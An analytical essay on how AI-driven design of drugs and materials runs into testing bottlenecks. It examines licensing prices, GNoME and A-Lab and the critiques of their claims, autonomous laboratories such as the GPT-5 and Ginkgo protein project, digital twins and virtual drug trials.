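A drug candidate can be worth a lot before it is tested in humans if earlier drugs have tested its target. Novo Nordisk agreed to pay up to $2.6 billion for a drug that had not reached human trials (Waldron, 2026, *Novo agrees $2.6B deal for preclinical GLP-1/GIP drug from in-demand Hengrui*). That drug acts on two hormone systems that approved obesity drugs already target, so other companies' trials had removed much of the biological risk. Lilly's deal with Insilico may be similar, because pharmaphorum's *Lilly puts up to $2.75bn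 into Insilico alliance* cites a Financial Times report that the deal includes a GLP-1 drug.

The markets for Chinese and AI-designed drug candidates also overlap. *China AI drug-design deals swell as US scrutiny mounts* (Zhang, 2026) describes foreign drug companies buying AI-designed candidates from China to prepare for when their patents expire. The need to replace old drugs raises demand for candidates of every kind, which could mask the downward effect of cheap designs on prices.

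### What investors in design companies are buying

Investors have been far less cautious than drug companies. Xaira, which combines AI with its own laboratories, started in 2024 with $1 billion. Dubach reports a valuation of $1.3 billion for Chai Discovery, which works with Lilly on protein-based drugs. Dogum reports in *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026* that Isomorphic raised $5 billion in November 2026, about 60 times what Lilly and Novartis together paid it upfront in 2024.

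Sales of designs alone could hardly justify that sum. Novartis's upfront payment works out at $12.5 million per target, so Isomorphic would need 400 such payments to take in $5 billion. If it also earned every milestone payment, about 12 targets would bring in the same amount. Investors must therefore expect drugs that pass trials, whether Isomorphic develops them itself or earns milestones and royalties from partners. The company says it will spend part of the money on moving its own drugs towards clinical trials.

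Other large investments depend on trials. Enveda raised $311 million after early clinical results for two drugs. Pathos raised $237 million for software that helps choose which patients to enrol in cancer trials, which could raise the success rate directly. PwC found that among six listed AI drug companies in 2022, those with more drugs in clinical trials tended to have higher market values, while publications and partnerships had no clear link to market value. Six companies are too few to prove much, but the pattern matches the licensing prices.

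Xaira seeks partnerships partly to obtain datasets it lacks, according to its head of business development, Rachel Lane, who is quoted in BioSpace's *AI data becomes sticking point in biopharma dealmaking*. The same article reports the clearest exception to small upfront payments, a June deal in which Merck agreed to pay the AI company Protillion Biosciences $510 million upfront. That is more than the median upfront payment for a Phase II drug.

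The enthusiasm does not extend to every AI company. BioCentury's *AI biotechs punched above their weight in 1H26 venture megarounds* (2026) found that AI companies raised half of the 14 venture rounds of $200 million or more in the first half of 2026, but under a quarter of all rounds. Their median round was smaller than other biotechnology companies'. Santoro argues that competition is already reducing the returns from molecule design and that a method of preventing failures in Phase II and Phase III would be worth more.

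Investment in Boltz, which develops open-source models for designing molecules, is closer to a bet on designs alone. The company raised $110 million in November. Dogum reports that paying customers' use of Boltz's service had grown 50-fold since June. If the price per unit fell by less than 98 per cent over those months, customers' spending rose. Such growth would fit a price elasticity above one, but it may also reflect new customers and better models, and Boltz has not disclosed the starting level.

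## Predicted materials and the work of making them

Drug companies pay millions of dollars for a well-chosen molecule, but anyone can download hundreds of thousands of predicted crystals for free. Chemists have tried to make very few of these crystals, which suggests that price isn't what limits the use of designs. A predicted crystal is a set of atomic positions. Someone still has to find a way to get the atoms into those positions, check that it worked, measure whether the material is useful and learn to produce it by the tonne.

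### Stability at absolute zero

Researchers usually start by calculating whether a crystal would be stable. They estimate its energy with density functional theory (DFT), an approximate method of calculating how electrons behave in a solid. The crystal counts as stable if no other compound or mixture of compounds with the same overall composition has a lower energy.

Suppose elements A and B form a compound AB, with an energy 400 millielectronvolts (meV) per atom below that of the separate elements, and a program generates the candidate A₃B. The same atoms could instead form AB and leftover A, with half the atoms in each, for an average of −200 meV per atom. If A₃B has a calculated energy of −230 meV per atom, it is stable by 30 meV per atom. If its energy is −170 meV per atom, it could lower that energy by splitting into AB and A. It then lies 30 meV per atom above the convex hull, the boundary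 that joins the lowest-energy compounds on a chart of energy against composition.

The answer depends on knowing all the competing compounds. If someone later finds a compound A₂B at −320 meV, the best alternative for the atoms in A₃B becomes A₂B plus A, which averages −240 meV. A₃B, which was stable at −230 meV, is now 10 meV above the hull. Public databases often disagree for this reason, or because of errors in the calculated energies. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) looked up 31 predicted compounds that appear in more than one database and found that 14 were stable in one and unstable in another.

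The standard calculation also describes a perfect crystal at absolute zero, whereas chemists mostly make materials in hot furnaces. Schlesinger, Hjaltason and colleagues (2026), in *Thermodynamic assessment of machine learning models for solid-state synthesis prediction*, cite a survey of the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the main catalogue of crystals that people have made or found. The survey found that only about half were stable by this measure, though 90 per cent of the rest lay within 67 meV per atom of the hull. The Materials Project, a large public database of calculations, lists 21 forms of silica within 10 meV of the hull. Prein, O'Leary and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* that these do not include cristobalite, one of the most common forms.

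### Why a stable crystal may not form

A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, ran into most of the other obstacles. Over 17 days, its robots mixed powders, heated them and examined the products with X-rays, aiming to make 57 compounds that calculations rated as stable or nearly stable. They failed to make 17 of them. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, attribute 11 of the failures to slow reactions. In one other case an ingredient evaporated before it could react, and in another the sample melted and solidified as a glass. Three other targets were probably never stable, and errors in the calculations had made them seem so.

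Slow reactions are common because powders tend to react two at a time and form other compounds on the way to the target. If one of these intermediates is almost as stable as the target, little energy remains to drive the last step. A-Lab's first recipes for a calcium iron phosphate formed two intermediates, and their reaction to form the target released only 8 meV per atom. Its software then selected ingredients that formed a different intermediate, which raised the energy released in the last step to 77 meV per atom, and the yield rose by about 70 per cent.

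The choice of ingredients therefore matters as much as the target, and the energy above the hull does not account for it. Schlesinger and colleagues compare two oxides of lanthanum, one with niobium and one with gallium, that lie almost the same distance above the hull. The usual ingredients for the niobium compound strongly favor forming something else, and its score on a measure of competition from unwanted products is two and a half times as bad as the gallium compound's.

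Disorder is a subtler problem. The databases give each element its own positions in the crystal, but in real crystals two elements often share the same positions at random. Heat favours sharing. If two elements occupy a set of positions in equal numbers, mixing them lowers the free energy, for each shared position, by

k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At 1,000 °C this comes to about 76 meV, or 38 meV per atom if half the atoms are on shared positions. An ordered crystal whose advantage over the disordered version is smaller than that at absolute zero will not be the stable form in the furnace. By comparison, the predictions that did form in Di Gianluca and colleagues' experiments had typically been stable by only about 25 meV against other compositions.

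A disordered product may also be an old material. Microsoft's generative model MatterGen generated a design for an oxide of tantalum and chromium, and chemists made a disordered version whose stiffness was within 20 per cent of the prediction. According to Di Gianluca and colleagues, the disordered form had already been made in 1971, although *Generative design of inorganic materials* (Recatala-Gomez, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes the MatterGen result as the first discovery of a new material with generative AI.

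### From 2.2 million predictions to 736 crystals

GNoME, a system that Google DeepMind announced in November 2023, made the largest single addition to the number of predicted materials. It generated candidates mainly by swapping elements in known crystals. A neural network estimated their energies, DFT calculations checked the most promising ones, and the network was then retrained on the results. Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023) report in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* that over six rounds, the share of checked structures that DFT confirmed as stable rose from under 6 per cent to over 80 per cent.

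| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidate structures generated | over 1 billion |
| Stable against previously known compounds | 2.2 million |
| Still stable when the predictions compete with one another | 381,000 |
| Matched to crystals that chemists made independently | 736 |

Like A₃B in the example, more than four-fifths of the 2.2 million structures dropped out because GNoME itself had found something more stable. The often-quoted figure of 2.2 million is therefore the number of structures that were stable when compared with a list that did not yet include GNoME's own finds.

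The 736 matches are good evidence that GNoME's predictions include real crystals. The chemists who made those crystals were doing their own work, and GNoME's developers found the matches afterwards, so the matches are not evidence that GNoME led anyone to make one. They also do not imply a success rate of 0.2 per cent, because hardly anyone had tried to make the other 380,000. The same objection applies to a figure in Lambard (2026), *Beyond Structure*, that fewer than 2 per cent of more than 50,000 promising predicted phases exist in experiments.

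A better check is to count how many newly recorded compounds GNoME had already predicted. The Materials Project added 3,182 compositions after the developers took their starting data in March 2021. GNoME had predicted 2,202 of them, 91 per cent with the right structure, so it got both composition and structure right for about 63 per cent of the additions. That is impressive, although the Materials Project also adds compounds that exist only as calculations.

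Testing all 381,000 predicted crystals is not feasible for now. At A-Lab's pace of 57 targets in 17 days, one such laboratory would need about 310 years to attempt each crystal once. Those attempts would show which crystals exist, but not what most of them are good for.

Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, materials scientists in Santa Barbara, looked for compounds in the GNoME list that were novel, credible and useful. Their 2024 paper, *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, found scant evidence of any that were all three. 404 Media reports that they examined a random sample of the structures and that none met all three conditions, though they expected the full list to contain some strikingly new compounds. They also objected to the word "material", which they would keep for something with a demonstrated use. A DeepMind spokesperson said the company stood by "all claims"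 in its GNoME paper, according to Silicon Republic.

It is a little unfair to demand usefulness, because almost no compound can be shown to be useful before somebody has made and measured it. The complaints about novelty and credibility are more serious, since better screening could have addressed them without any experiment. The list also has a use that the critics' test leaves out. Researchers used GNoME's calculations to train models of the forces between atoms, and those models can simulate how well ions move through materials that were not in the training data. A predicted compound may therefore improve later screening even if nobody ever makes it.

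### A-Lab and its critics

The A-Lab paper appeared on the same day as GNoME's and originally reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets. That rate, more than two new compounds a day, would have greatly eased the shortage of tests.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) re-examined the X-ray data in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that none of the compounds was new. In about two-thirds of the claimed successes, A-Lab had probably made a known disordered compound and mistaken it for the predicted ordered one. In half of the successes, the measured pattern fit the proposed structure very poorly. Five of the compounds were in the family of Naples yellow, a lead antimony pigment used in ancient Egypt. The critics had to reconstruct the data from published graphs and did not consider their own fits definitive. But showing that a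 material is new requires ruling out the known alternatives, and A-Lab had not done so.

A-Lab's scientists replied in January 2026 in *Author Correction* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2026). They explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. After reanalysing the patterns by hand, they now counted 36 successes out of 57, with four more inconclusive. They also removed one compound that had been in the software's training data by mistake.

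The correction settles the dispute over novelty in the critics' favour. The remaining disagreement is about what counts as making the target. The A-Lab team accepts a disordered version of the predicted crystal, while Leeman and colleagues regard that as a different substance, and usually one already known. On A-Lab's definition, a success rate of 63 per cent is a real achievement in automation, but it is little guide to how often a list of predictions leads to a new material. Recatala-Gomez and colleagues, whose co-authors include one of A-Lab's leaders, still cite the original figure, writing that an autonomous laboratory made 41 compounds in 17 days.

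Another famous figure, a 44 per cent rise in materials discovered after scientists at a large American company began using AI, deserves no weight. It comes from a 2024 paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student in economics at MIT. MIT announced in May 2025 that it had no confidence in the paper's data or findings.

### Better tests of the lists

In two later experiments, researchers took candidates from the public databases and were more careful about novelty. Prein and colleagues, most of them at the French company Altrove, began with 4.4 million computed structures. They trained a model on which compositions chemists had already made, and it rated 1.3 million structures as makeable. They kept only the highest-scoring structures without platinum-group metals, which left about 15,000, and then only the non-toxic oxides, which left about 500. A human expert and a language model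 with web access then cut the list to 80. From these, the team chose 24 with similar recipes so that each batch of 12 could share a furnace.

Eight of the 24 samples stuck to their crucibles, and seven of the other 16 contained the target material. The laboratory work took three days, with one attempt at each target. But most of the seven materials turned out to have been reported before. The one that seems to be wholly new, a form of an yttrium, manganese and iron oxide, made up 3.3 per cent of its sample.

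Di Gianluca and colleagues at the University of Florida tried to make 34 predicted compounds by melting their ingredients together with an electric arc, a quick, cheap method. Eight formed the predicted structure or a close relative, and three of those were already known. By a strict standard, the experiment produced three new compounds, all containing platinum, and the first known structure of a fourth compound, which another group had reported in 1974.

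Gautier and colleagues had done far better in 2015, before the current wave of AI. They searched a single family of 483 compositions whose chemistry was well understood, calculated the competing compounds for each, and tried to make 16.

| Experiment | Compounds attempted | Target formed | New to science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gautier and colleagues | 16 | 15 | 15 |
| A-Lab, as corrected | 57 | 36 | 0, according to Leeman and colleagues |
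| Prein and colleagues | 16 | 7 | 1 |
| Di Gianluca and colleagues | 34 | 8 | 3 |

The studies define success differently, so the third column does not rank the methods, but the contrast in the last column is still large. Gautier and colleagues' candidates lay much further below the hull than most database entries, by at least 130 meV per atom for the six purest products, and most had little tendency to disorder. Narayan and co-workers took a similar approach to sulphides and selenides but made none of their 15 candidates, so careful calculation alone did not guarantee success.

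The Florida results suggest a better way to choose candidates. Eleven of the 34 had a low predicted risk of disorder, lay below the hull in one large database, and passed a test of whether small vibrations would make the crystal collapse. Eight of those 11 formed, and none of the other 23 did. A laboratory that had applied all three checks first would have needed 1.4 attempts for each success instead of 4.3, without any new DFT calculations. This is the strongest evidence in materials science for the view that a small amount of computation can replace physical tests. But the researchers chose the three checks after seeing the results, so the checks may work less well on a new list. Even a threefold gain would be smaller than the fourfold gain that restored spending on designs in the earlier example with Hicks's formula.

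### Predicting what chemists can make

Several groups have trained models to predict directly whether a material can be synthesized. The main difficulty is that chemists seldom publish failures. A compound missing from the record may be impossible to make, or nobody may have tried, so a model has to learn from successes and unknowns.

Schlesinger and colleagues found a way to check such models without failed experiments. They calculated the target's energy above the hull and the strength of competition from unwanted products for 2,495 published reactions. From these they worked out the limits within which successful syntheses nearly always fall. They then used a generative model to create 2,673 oxides, and only 16 per cent fell within both limits.

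| Model | Share of invented oxides predicted to be makeable |
|---|---|
| PU-CGNF | 77% |
| SynCoTrain | 72% |
| PU-CGCNN | 50% |
| SynthNN | 14% |
| Within both energy limits | 16% |

The first three models accepted between 39 and 66 per cent of the most unstable compounds, which is far too many, since a chemist would be very surprised to make one. A laboratory that relied on these models would attempt many syntheses that fail. SynthNN came closest to the energy limits, but it also rejected three-quarters of the fully stable compounds.

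SynthNN did badly in a different comparison, which Prein and colleagues ran on compounds from the Materials Project. Only 43 per cent of the compounds it approved were recorded as having been made, compared with 53 per cent for a simple cut-off on energy above the hull and 76 per cent for their own model. The two studies used different compounds and thresholds, so both results can be right, but the disagreement makes it hard for a laboratory to know how far to trust any of these screens. Schlesinger and colleagues conclude that current models are probably no more useful than energy calculations, which take minutes or hours per material, while an experiment takes days.

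More than four-fifths of the new formulas that chemists add to the ICSD belong to structural families already in it, and the large computed collections depart from those families more than chemists' later discoveries do. A model that learns from past successes will therefore favour familiar chemistry. This raises its hit rate, but the model may reject the unusual materials that would justify an expensive search.

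Other researchers want software to predict the recipe as well as the crystal. Lambard argues that AI should design the recipe, including the ingredients, temperatures and sequence, because a structure without a recipe leaves the hardest part undone. In February, MIT (2026) announced a model that suggests synthesis routes and said it could remove a huge bottleneck. A-Lab ran 353 recipes to obtain its 36 compounds, about ten for each, and only 30 per cent of the recipes produced their target, so there is plenty of room for improvement. Its best recipes were for compounds that closely resembled known ones, so recipe models will probably help least with the predicted materials that are least like known ones.

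Failed recipes can also make later tests unnecessary. A-Lab recorded 88 reactions between pairs of substances, and its software skipped any new recipe that would lead to intermediates that had already failed in the laboratory. In favourable cases, this removed up to 80 per cent of the possible recipes. It works only if somebody has run the first experiments and kept the results. Smit and Garcia (2026), in *The data-only illusion in materials discovery*, think data will remain too scarce for AI to manage without deep chemical knowledge.

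### From the first gram to the factory

Once a compound exists, someone has to measure its properties, build it into a device, and find a way to make it in bulk. A laboratory sample weighs a few grams, while a battery factory may need 10,000 tonnes of a material a year. Lambard lists failure at larger scale as one reason promising structures are never used. A large batch heats less evenly than a small one, and ingredients cheap enough for a factory contain more impurities.

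Lithium iron phosphate, now one of the main materials in electric-car batteries, shows how long it can take to turn a known material into a widely used product. The compound occurs in nature as a mineral, so nobody had to predict its structure. Padhi, Nanjundaswamy and Goodenough, at the University of Texas, reported in 1997 that it could serve as a battery's positive electrode. It was cheap and safe but conducted electricity so poorly that only about 60 per cent of its lithium could move in and out, even at low currents. In 1999 a group that included Michel Armand improved it by coating the particles with carbon. Manufacturers then had to learn to make very small, evenly coated particles in quantity. A123 Systems, founded in 2001, supplied cells for cordless power tools that went on sale in 2006, nine years after the first report. Widespread use in cars took about another 15 years.

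The formula stayed the same throughout, and the work went into coatings, particle sizes and factory processes. Lithium cobalt oxide, the electrode in the first commercial lithium-ion batteries, took a similar 11 years, from 1980 to 1991. Both are successes, and materials abandoned halfway do not appear in such histories. The US government's Materials Genome Initiative began in 2011 with the aim of halving the usual time from first research to first use, which it put at 10 to 20 years.

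AI may shorten some of this work. Lambard thinks existing software is well suited to adjusting temperatures, times and concentrations for a known material, which is a large part of scaling up, but much less ready to devise a procedure for a new one. Companies have a strong incentive to speed up the later stages. If investors discount future income by 10 per cent a year, $100 million received in 15 years is worth about $24 million today, and $39 million if received in ten. A company that already gets its crystal structures free would therefore gain about $15 million by reaching the market five years sooner, and nothing from cheaper designs.

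## Automated laboratories and simulated tests

To bring a product to market five years sooner, a company has to shorten its tests or do without some. Automated laboratories, where software chooses experiments and robots run them, could shorten tests, and simulations could replace some of them.

### Amdahl's formula

The computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that speeding up one part of a job helps little if that part takes up little of the time. If p is the share of a project's time that someone accelerates, and s is the factor by which that part gets faster, then

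speed-up = 1 ÷ [(1 − p) + p/s]

This s is unrelated to the s in Hicks's formula. In Blekhman's example, thinking takes 5 per cent of a project, so even infinitely fast thinking would make the project only about 1.05 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.95).

Faster laboratory work can save far more time. The table uses an illustrative 100-week biology project, with 5 weeks of reading and planning, 45 weeks of bench work, 30 weeks waiting for cells and animals to grow, and 20 weeks waiting for approvals, deliveries and instruments. Each row includes the improvements from the rows above it.

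| Change | Weeks needed | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1 |
| Thinking takes no time | 95 | 1.05 |
| Bench work becomes 10 times faster | 54.5 | 1.8 |
| Bench work becomes 100 times faster | 50.5 | 2.0 |
| Approvals, deliveries and instruments take a quarter of the time | 35.5 | 2.8 |

Going from robots ten times faster than people to robots a hundred times faster saves only four weeks, while quicker approvals and deliveries save 15 weeks. In the last row, about 85 per cent of the remaining time is spent waiting for living things to grow. Blekhman gives real examples of such waits, including mouse colonies that take many months to breed and disease models that give no useful result until the animals have aged.

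The formula can also show how much of the work must have been accelerated to produce a given speed-up. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) describes how Sargent and colleagues used robots and machine learning to find a record-performing catalyst for turning carbon dioxide into propylene, a raw material for plastics. The search took 5 weeks instead of an estimated 60. A twelvefold speed-up is possible only if the accelerated work took up at least 92 per cent of the original time. That is believable for a catalyst, which doesn't require animal testing or ethics approval. But nobody tested the 60-week estimate, and some of the saving probably came from needing fewer experiments.

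Amdahl's formula assumes a project of fixed size, but a laboratory can also use better equipment to attempt more in the same time. An incubator can hold fifty plates of samples for 20 hours as easily as one.

### How a closed loop works

In a closed loop, each result goes back to the software that chooses the next experiment. *Exploring self-driving labs for optoelectronic materials* (2026) explains that the software usually fits a statistical model to all the measurements so far. The model then predicts a result, with a margin of error, for any untried recipe.

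Suppose the best material so far scores 81. The model predicts a score of 80 for recipe A, with a standard deviation of 2, and 75 for recipe B, with a standard deviation of 15. Recipe A has the higher predicted score but little chance of scoring much above 81. If a result below 81 counts as zero improvement, the expected improvement is 0.4 points for A and 3.5 for B, so the software picks B. Robots make the material, instruments measure it, and the software refits the model with the result, which also changes the predictions for similar recipes.

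OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a company that builds automated laboratories, put a language model in charge of choosing the experiments. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, describe the project, which aimed to lower the cost of making proteins in an extract of broken-up bacteria instead of in living cells. Each round worked as follows:

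1. GPT-5 wrote recipes for plastic plates with 384 tiny wells. Each plate held 78 recipes in four copies, plus samples for comparison.
2. A program checked that the laboratory stocked the ingredients and that the volumes were allowed.
3. Robots in Boston dispensed the ingredients, then added DNA and bacterial extract.
4. The plates usually sat at 30 °C for 20 hours while the mixture made a protein that glows green.
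5. An instrument measured the glow to work out how much protein each well contained.
6. GPT-5 received the results, wrote notes on what might explain them and designed the next plates.

The laboratory tested 36,000 mixtures in six months, or about 200 a day. At the prices the researchers used, the ingredients for one well of their cheapest recipe cost about three cents, not counting plates, robots or staff. Smith and colleagues say that materials, not wages, make up most of the cost of experiments in such laboratories. If so, removing the remaining human work would save little compared with using cheaper ingredients or smaller samples.

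### What the protein experiment showed

The best recipe made the protein for $422 a gram, down from the record of $698 that Olsen and colleagues set in 2025. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) credits this 40 per cent saving to the AI-driven laboratory, but people contributed much of it.

The new mixture was about 23 per cent cheaper per litre and yielded 27 per cent more protein. More than four-fifths of the saving per litre came from using less bacterial extract and DNA, but the standard protocol fixed both amounts, so GPT-5 did not set them. Ginkgo's staff also improved the extract and the DNA halfway through. At about the same time, the researchers gave GPT-5 internet access and the paper by Olsen and colleagues. The biggest improvement followed, and nobody can tell how much each change contributed. The new mixture was also compared with a published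 figure for the record, not with a side-by-side run of the old recipe.

Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* calls the speed unprecedented. That is fair for the number of mixtures, but the project had only six rounds. If all the plates in a round had sat in the incubator together, six rounds would have needed five days of incubation. The rest of the six months went on running hundreds of plates and keeping the laboratory working. In early plates, copies of the same recipe often differed by more than 40 per cent. Staff had to reformulate ingredients that the dispensers handled badly and buy new ones that GPT-5 suggested. When the laboratory was busy, some plates stayed in the incubator for up to 30 hours, so even an automated laboratory can run short of test capacity.

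A cheap automated test can also be an imperfect screen for the test that matters. People retested the best recipes by hand in larger tubes, where the mixture gets more oxygen. Of the six recipes that Smith and colleagues list, the one with the lowest cost in tubes produced the least protein in the small wells, and the one that did best in the wells came fifth in the tubes. The well measurements were noisy, and these six had already beaten thousands of others, so testing in wells may still be a good way to reject poor recipes. In a separate trial on 12 other proteins, one recipe produced detectable amounts of nine and useful amounts of six.

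### Where robots get stuck

This project suited robots because it used only liquids and the result was a glow. Coley (2026), in *AI & the Discovery of Molecules through Autonomous Laboratories*, calls the distance between designing a molecule and making it the "execution gap". Powders stick, thick liquids pour badly and some intermediate chemicals decay. Recipes written by software leave out much of the detail a robot needs, and some molecules take months or years to make. Coley, who builds autonomous laboratories at MIT, says the best ones work quickly and reliably only within a narrow range of experiments.

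*Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) reports that A-Lab now completes its cycles about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. But when a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out, the robots can't always recover by themselves. A graduate student then gets a message, logs in and tries to fix the problem using the laboratory's cameras.

Long procedures need very reliable steps. If each step in a 20-step procedure works 99 per cent of the time, the whole procedure works 82 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per step, it works only 36 per cent of the time. Some failures, unlike a jam, let the machine keep running and produce wrong data without warning. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists contamination, sample mix-ups and gradual drift among the problems that affect biological experiments.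 A wrong software command can also damage equipment or waste scarce materials, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out.

Results can also be hard to interpret, as the dispute over A-Lab's X-ray patterns showed. In November 2026 OpenAI published 100 tasks that test whether AI can interpret raw data from routine biology experiments. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains that existing tests rely on images chosen for scientific papers, while everyday work involves failed experiments and conflicting observations. The company says its models still fall short in some areas.

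A laboratory may change a proposed test to use materials it already has. Robin, an AI system from the nonprofit FutureHouse, proposed testing treatments for a form of blindness on cells taken directly from the retina. A reader of Blekhman's essay noticed that the researchers instead used a standard cell line, which was available and quicker to use. This probably made the test less representative of the disease.

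Animal tests are even harder to speed up. Capable, the start-up with the 24-hour laboratory, lists six parts to its system, and only one designs drugs. The others include making compounds quickly, checking their quality and testing them in cells and mice. Capable is still hiring engineers to connect its robots, and its 24-hour figure comes from an announcement, not a published study. A day is long enough to see whether a compound reaches a mouse's bloodstream, but not to see whether it slows a disease over months.

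### Speed and discovery

The speed of an automated laboratory depends heavily on what it handles. *Infrastructure First* (2026) estimates that a chemist working by hand can run no more than about ten organic reactions a day, and cites an automated system that can make up to 6,048 thin films a day, or about one every 14 seconds.

| Laboratory | Speed | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Thin-film system | up to 6,048 films a day | – |
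| Sargent and colleagues | 30 catalysts tested in two hours | Record catalyst in 5 weeks |
| OpenAI and Ginkgo | about 200 mixtures a day | Protein 40 per cent cheaper than the record |
| A-Lab, 2023 | about 20 recipes a day | 36 of 57 targets made, none new according to critics |

The film figure is a maximum rate, and a film takes much less work than a powder that has to spend hours in a furnace. Coley argues that success should be measured by how much faster people learn, not by the number of experiments.

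Several recent projects have made new discoveries in biology. Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden linked language models and automated reasoning to a robot named Eve, which ran experiments on brewer's yeast and used the results to refine its hypotheses. Wik (2026), in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*, reports that the work appeared in the *Journal of the Royal Society Interface* and that people still set the research priorities. Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality* describes a loop that found proteins that bind very tightly to cancer targets. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports laboratory evidence that the models' protein designs bind to five targets.

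Binding tests are quick and easy to run in large numbers, which helps explain why AI developers choose them. But molecules that bind to a target were already plentiful. More binding data will therefore help most if models can also be trained on it to predict something harder to find, such as which targets matter in patients.

Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist originally only proposed hypotheses. Le Fil IA's *L'IA co-chercheuse de Google DeepMind planifie désormais des expériences* (2026) reports that it can now plan experiments and operate laboratory equipment. According to the article, DeepMind says experiments have confirmed the system's results in three fields, including the synthesis of new materials. In December 2025, the company announced that it would open an automated materials laboratory in Britain in 2026. There seem to be no published results from that laboratory yet.

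### Who is paying for more test capacity

Many investors now fund automated laboratories, as one would expect if tests are scarce and candidate designs are good. Lila Sciences, which is building what it calls "AI Science Factories", has raised $235 million, according to R&D World's *Benchling bets lab automation can ground AI co-scientists in the physical world*. Medra has raised $52 million for robots that its chief executive says can operate more than three-quarters of the instruments scientists already use. Newsroom America reports that in December 2026 Amazon committed up to $100 million to a programme with Lila that will test coolants, fuels, packaging and quantum materials.

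Periodic Labs is a similar venture in materials. Its co-founder Liam Fedus helped create ChatGPT and is the subject of 机器之心's *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026), whose title translates in part as "after mathematics, AI should go to the laboratory". Anthropic has opened its own biology laboratory, as Deutscher reported in *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab* (2026). SLAC (2026), a US national laboratory, announced in October that it would lead a government-funded project on autonomous research into catalysts.

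These announcements are evidence of what investors expect, not of what the laboratories can do. A purchase by a drug company is a little more informative, because the buyer will have to use the equipment. *Ginkgo Bioworks To Build Autonomous Lab At Novo's New U.S. R&D Site* reports that Novo had already hired Ginkgo for outside research and is now buying an automated laboratory for its own scientists in Massachusetts. Carnegie Mellon University is taking another approach, with a shared laboratory of more than 80 major instruments, which could raise test capacity for small companies that cannot afford their own robots.

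In Hicks's formula, this investment raises e, the elasticity of supply of tests, but so far only for laboratory tests. The commitments to Lila and Medra, including Amazon's, total at most $387 million, while drug companies spend about $140 billion a year on human trials, according to *AI companies run virtual drug trials*, an October 2026 Reuters report carried by KSL. It cites McKinsey's estimate that investment in AI drug discovery more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, to $8.4 billion. McKinsey found that most of the spending goes to areas where the technology already works best, such as designing molecules, rather than to the industry's main bottlenecks.

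### Simulations and cheaper measurements

A physics simulation calculates how atoms, fluids or structures should behave. It can replace laboratory measurements, as Schrödinger's software did in the search that led to zasocitinib. That drug's later success in patients is good evidence that the calculations were useful. But in the search for a battery electrolyte, the simulation greatly overestimated the conductivity. Researchers therefore need to check a simulation separately for each property it predicts.

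The software in Hur and Lee's *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (2026) tries to reach a goal in fewer rounds of testing and to make each round cheaper. A model predicts the result of an expensive, detailed measurement from a cheap, rough physical test, and the software runs the expensive measurement only when the prediction is too uncertain.

Suppose a laboratory has 100 samples, and each rough measurement costs $20 and each detailed one $500. Measuring every sample in detail costs $50,000. If the model is confident about 70 samples after the rough measurement, the laboratory pays $2,000 for rough measurements and $15,000 for detailed measurements of the other 30, which is about two-thirds less. Some of the model's confident predictions may be wrong, so the laboratory should also measure a few of the 70 in detail.

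### Digital twins

A digital twin is a computer model of a particular thing, such as an engine or a patient, that engineers or doctors keep up to date with measurements. It lets them try out a change without making it in reality. They can check the model by comparing its forecasts with what the engine or patient does next, but this gives little evidence of how well it predicts the effects of changes that nobody has ever made.

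In a drug trial, a digital twin can forecast how each patient would do without the drug. Statisticians can subtract this forecast from the patient's actual result, which removes some of the natural variation between people and reduces the number of participants needed. If the correlation between forecasts and results is c, that number is multiplied by 1 − c². A bone-density trial that needs 785 people would need about 400 with a correlation of 0.7, or about 590 at 0.5.

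This use is relatively safe because the trial still assigns real patients at random to the drug or a placebo. If the twins forecast poorly, they remove little variation and the trial needs nearly as many people as before, but the comparison between the groups remains fair. A trial that replaced the placebo group with twins would need fewer patients still, but any error in the forecasts would look like an effect of the drug.

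### Virtual drug trials

Some companies simulate an entire clinical trial. BioinvestGPT, a start-up in Copenhagen, uses genetic data to create virtual patients who meet a trial's entry rules, then simulates their response to a model of the drug. Some of these simulations take a month or less, while real trials take years. Drug companies use the simulations to decide which drugs to keep developing and which companies to buy. Alex Devereson of McKinsey says the industry is only beginning to try the method, so for now virtual trials screen drugs for real trials rather than replace them.

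BioinvestGPT's forecasts have had an unusually fair test, because the company gave them to Reuters in July 2026, before the results were known. Five of the first six were correct. BioinvestGPT predicted the failure of del-desiran, a muscular dystrophy drug from Novartis that investors had expected to succeed. Novartis's shares fell 11 per cent on the news. BioinvestGPT also correctly predicted the success of Moderna and Merck's cancer treatment and the failure of a heart drug from Novo Nordisk.

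Still, someone tossing a coin would get at least five out of six forecasts right about 11 per cent of the time. The record is compatible with a true accuracy from 36 to more than 99 per cent. One of the correct forecasts was of a "weak" benefit, which leaves more room for interpretation than a pass or a fail. If the true accuracy is 75 per cent, distinguishing it reliably from guessing would take about 30 forecasts.

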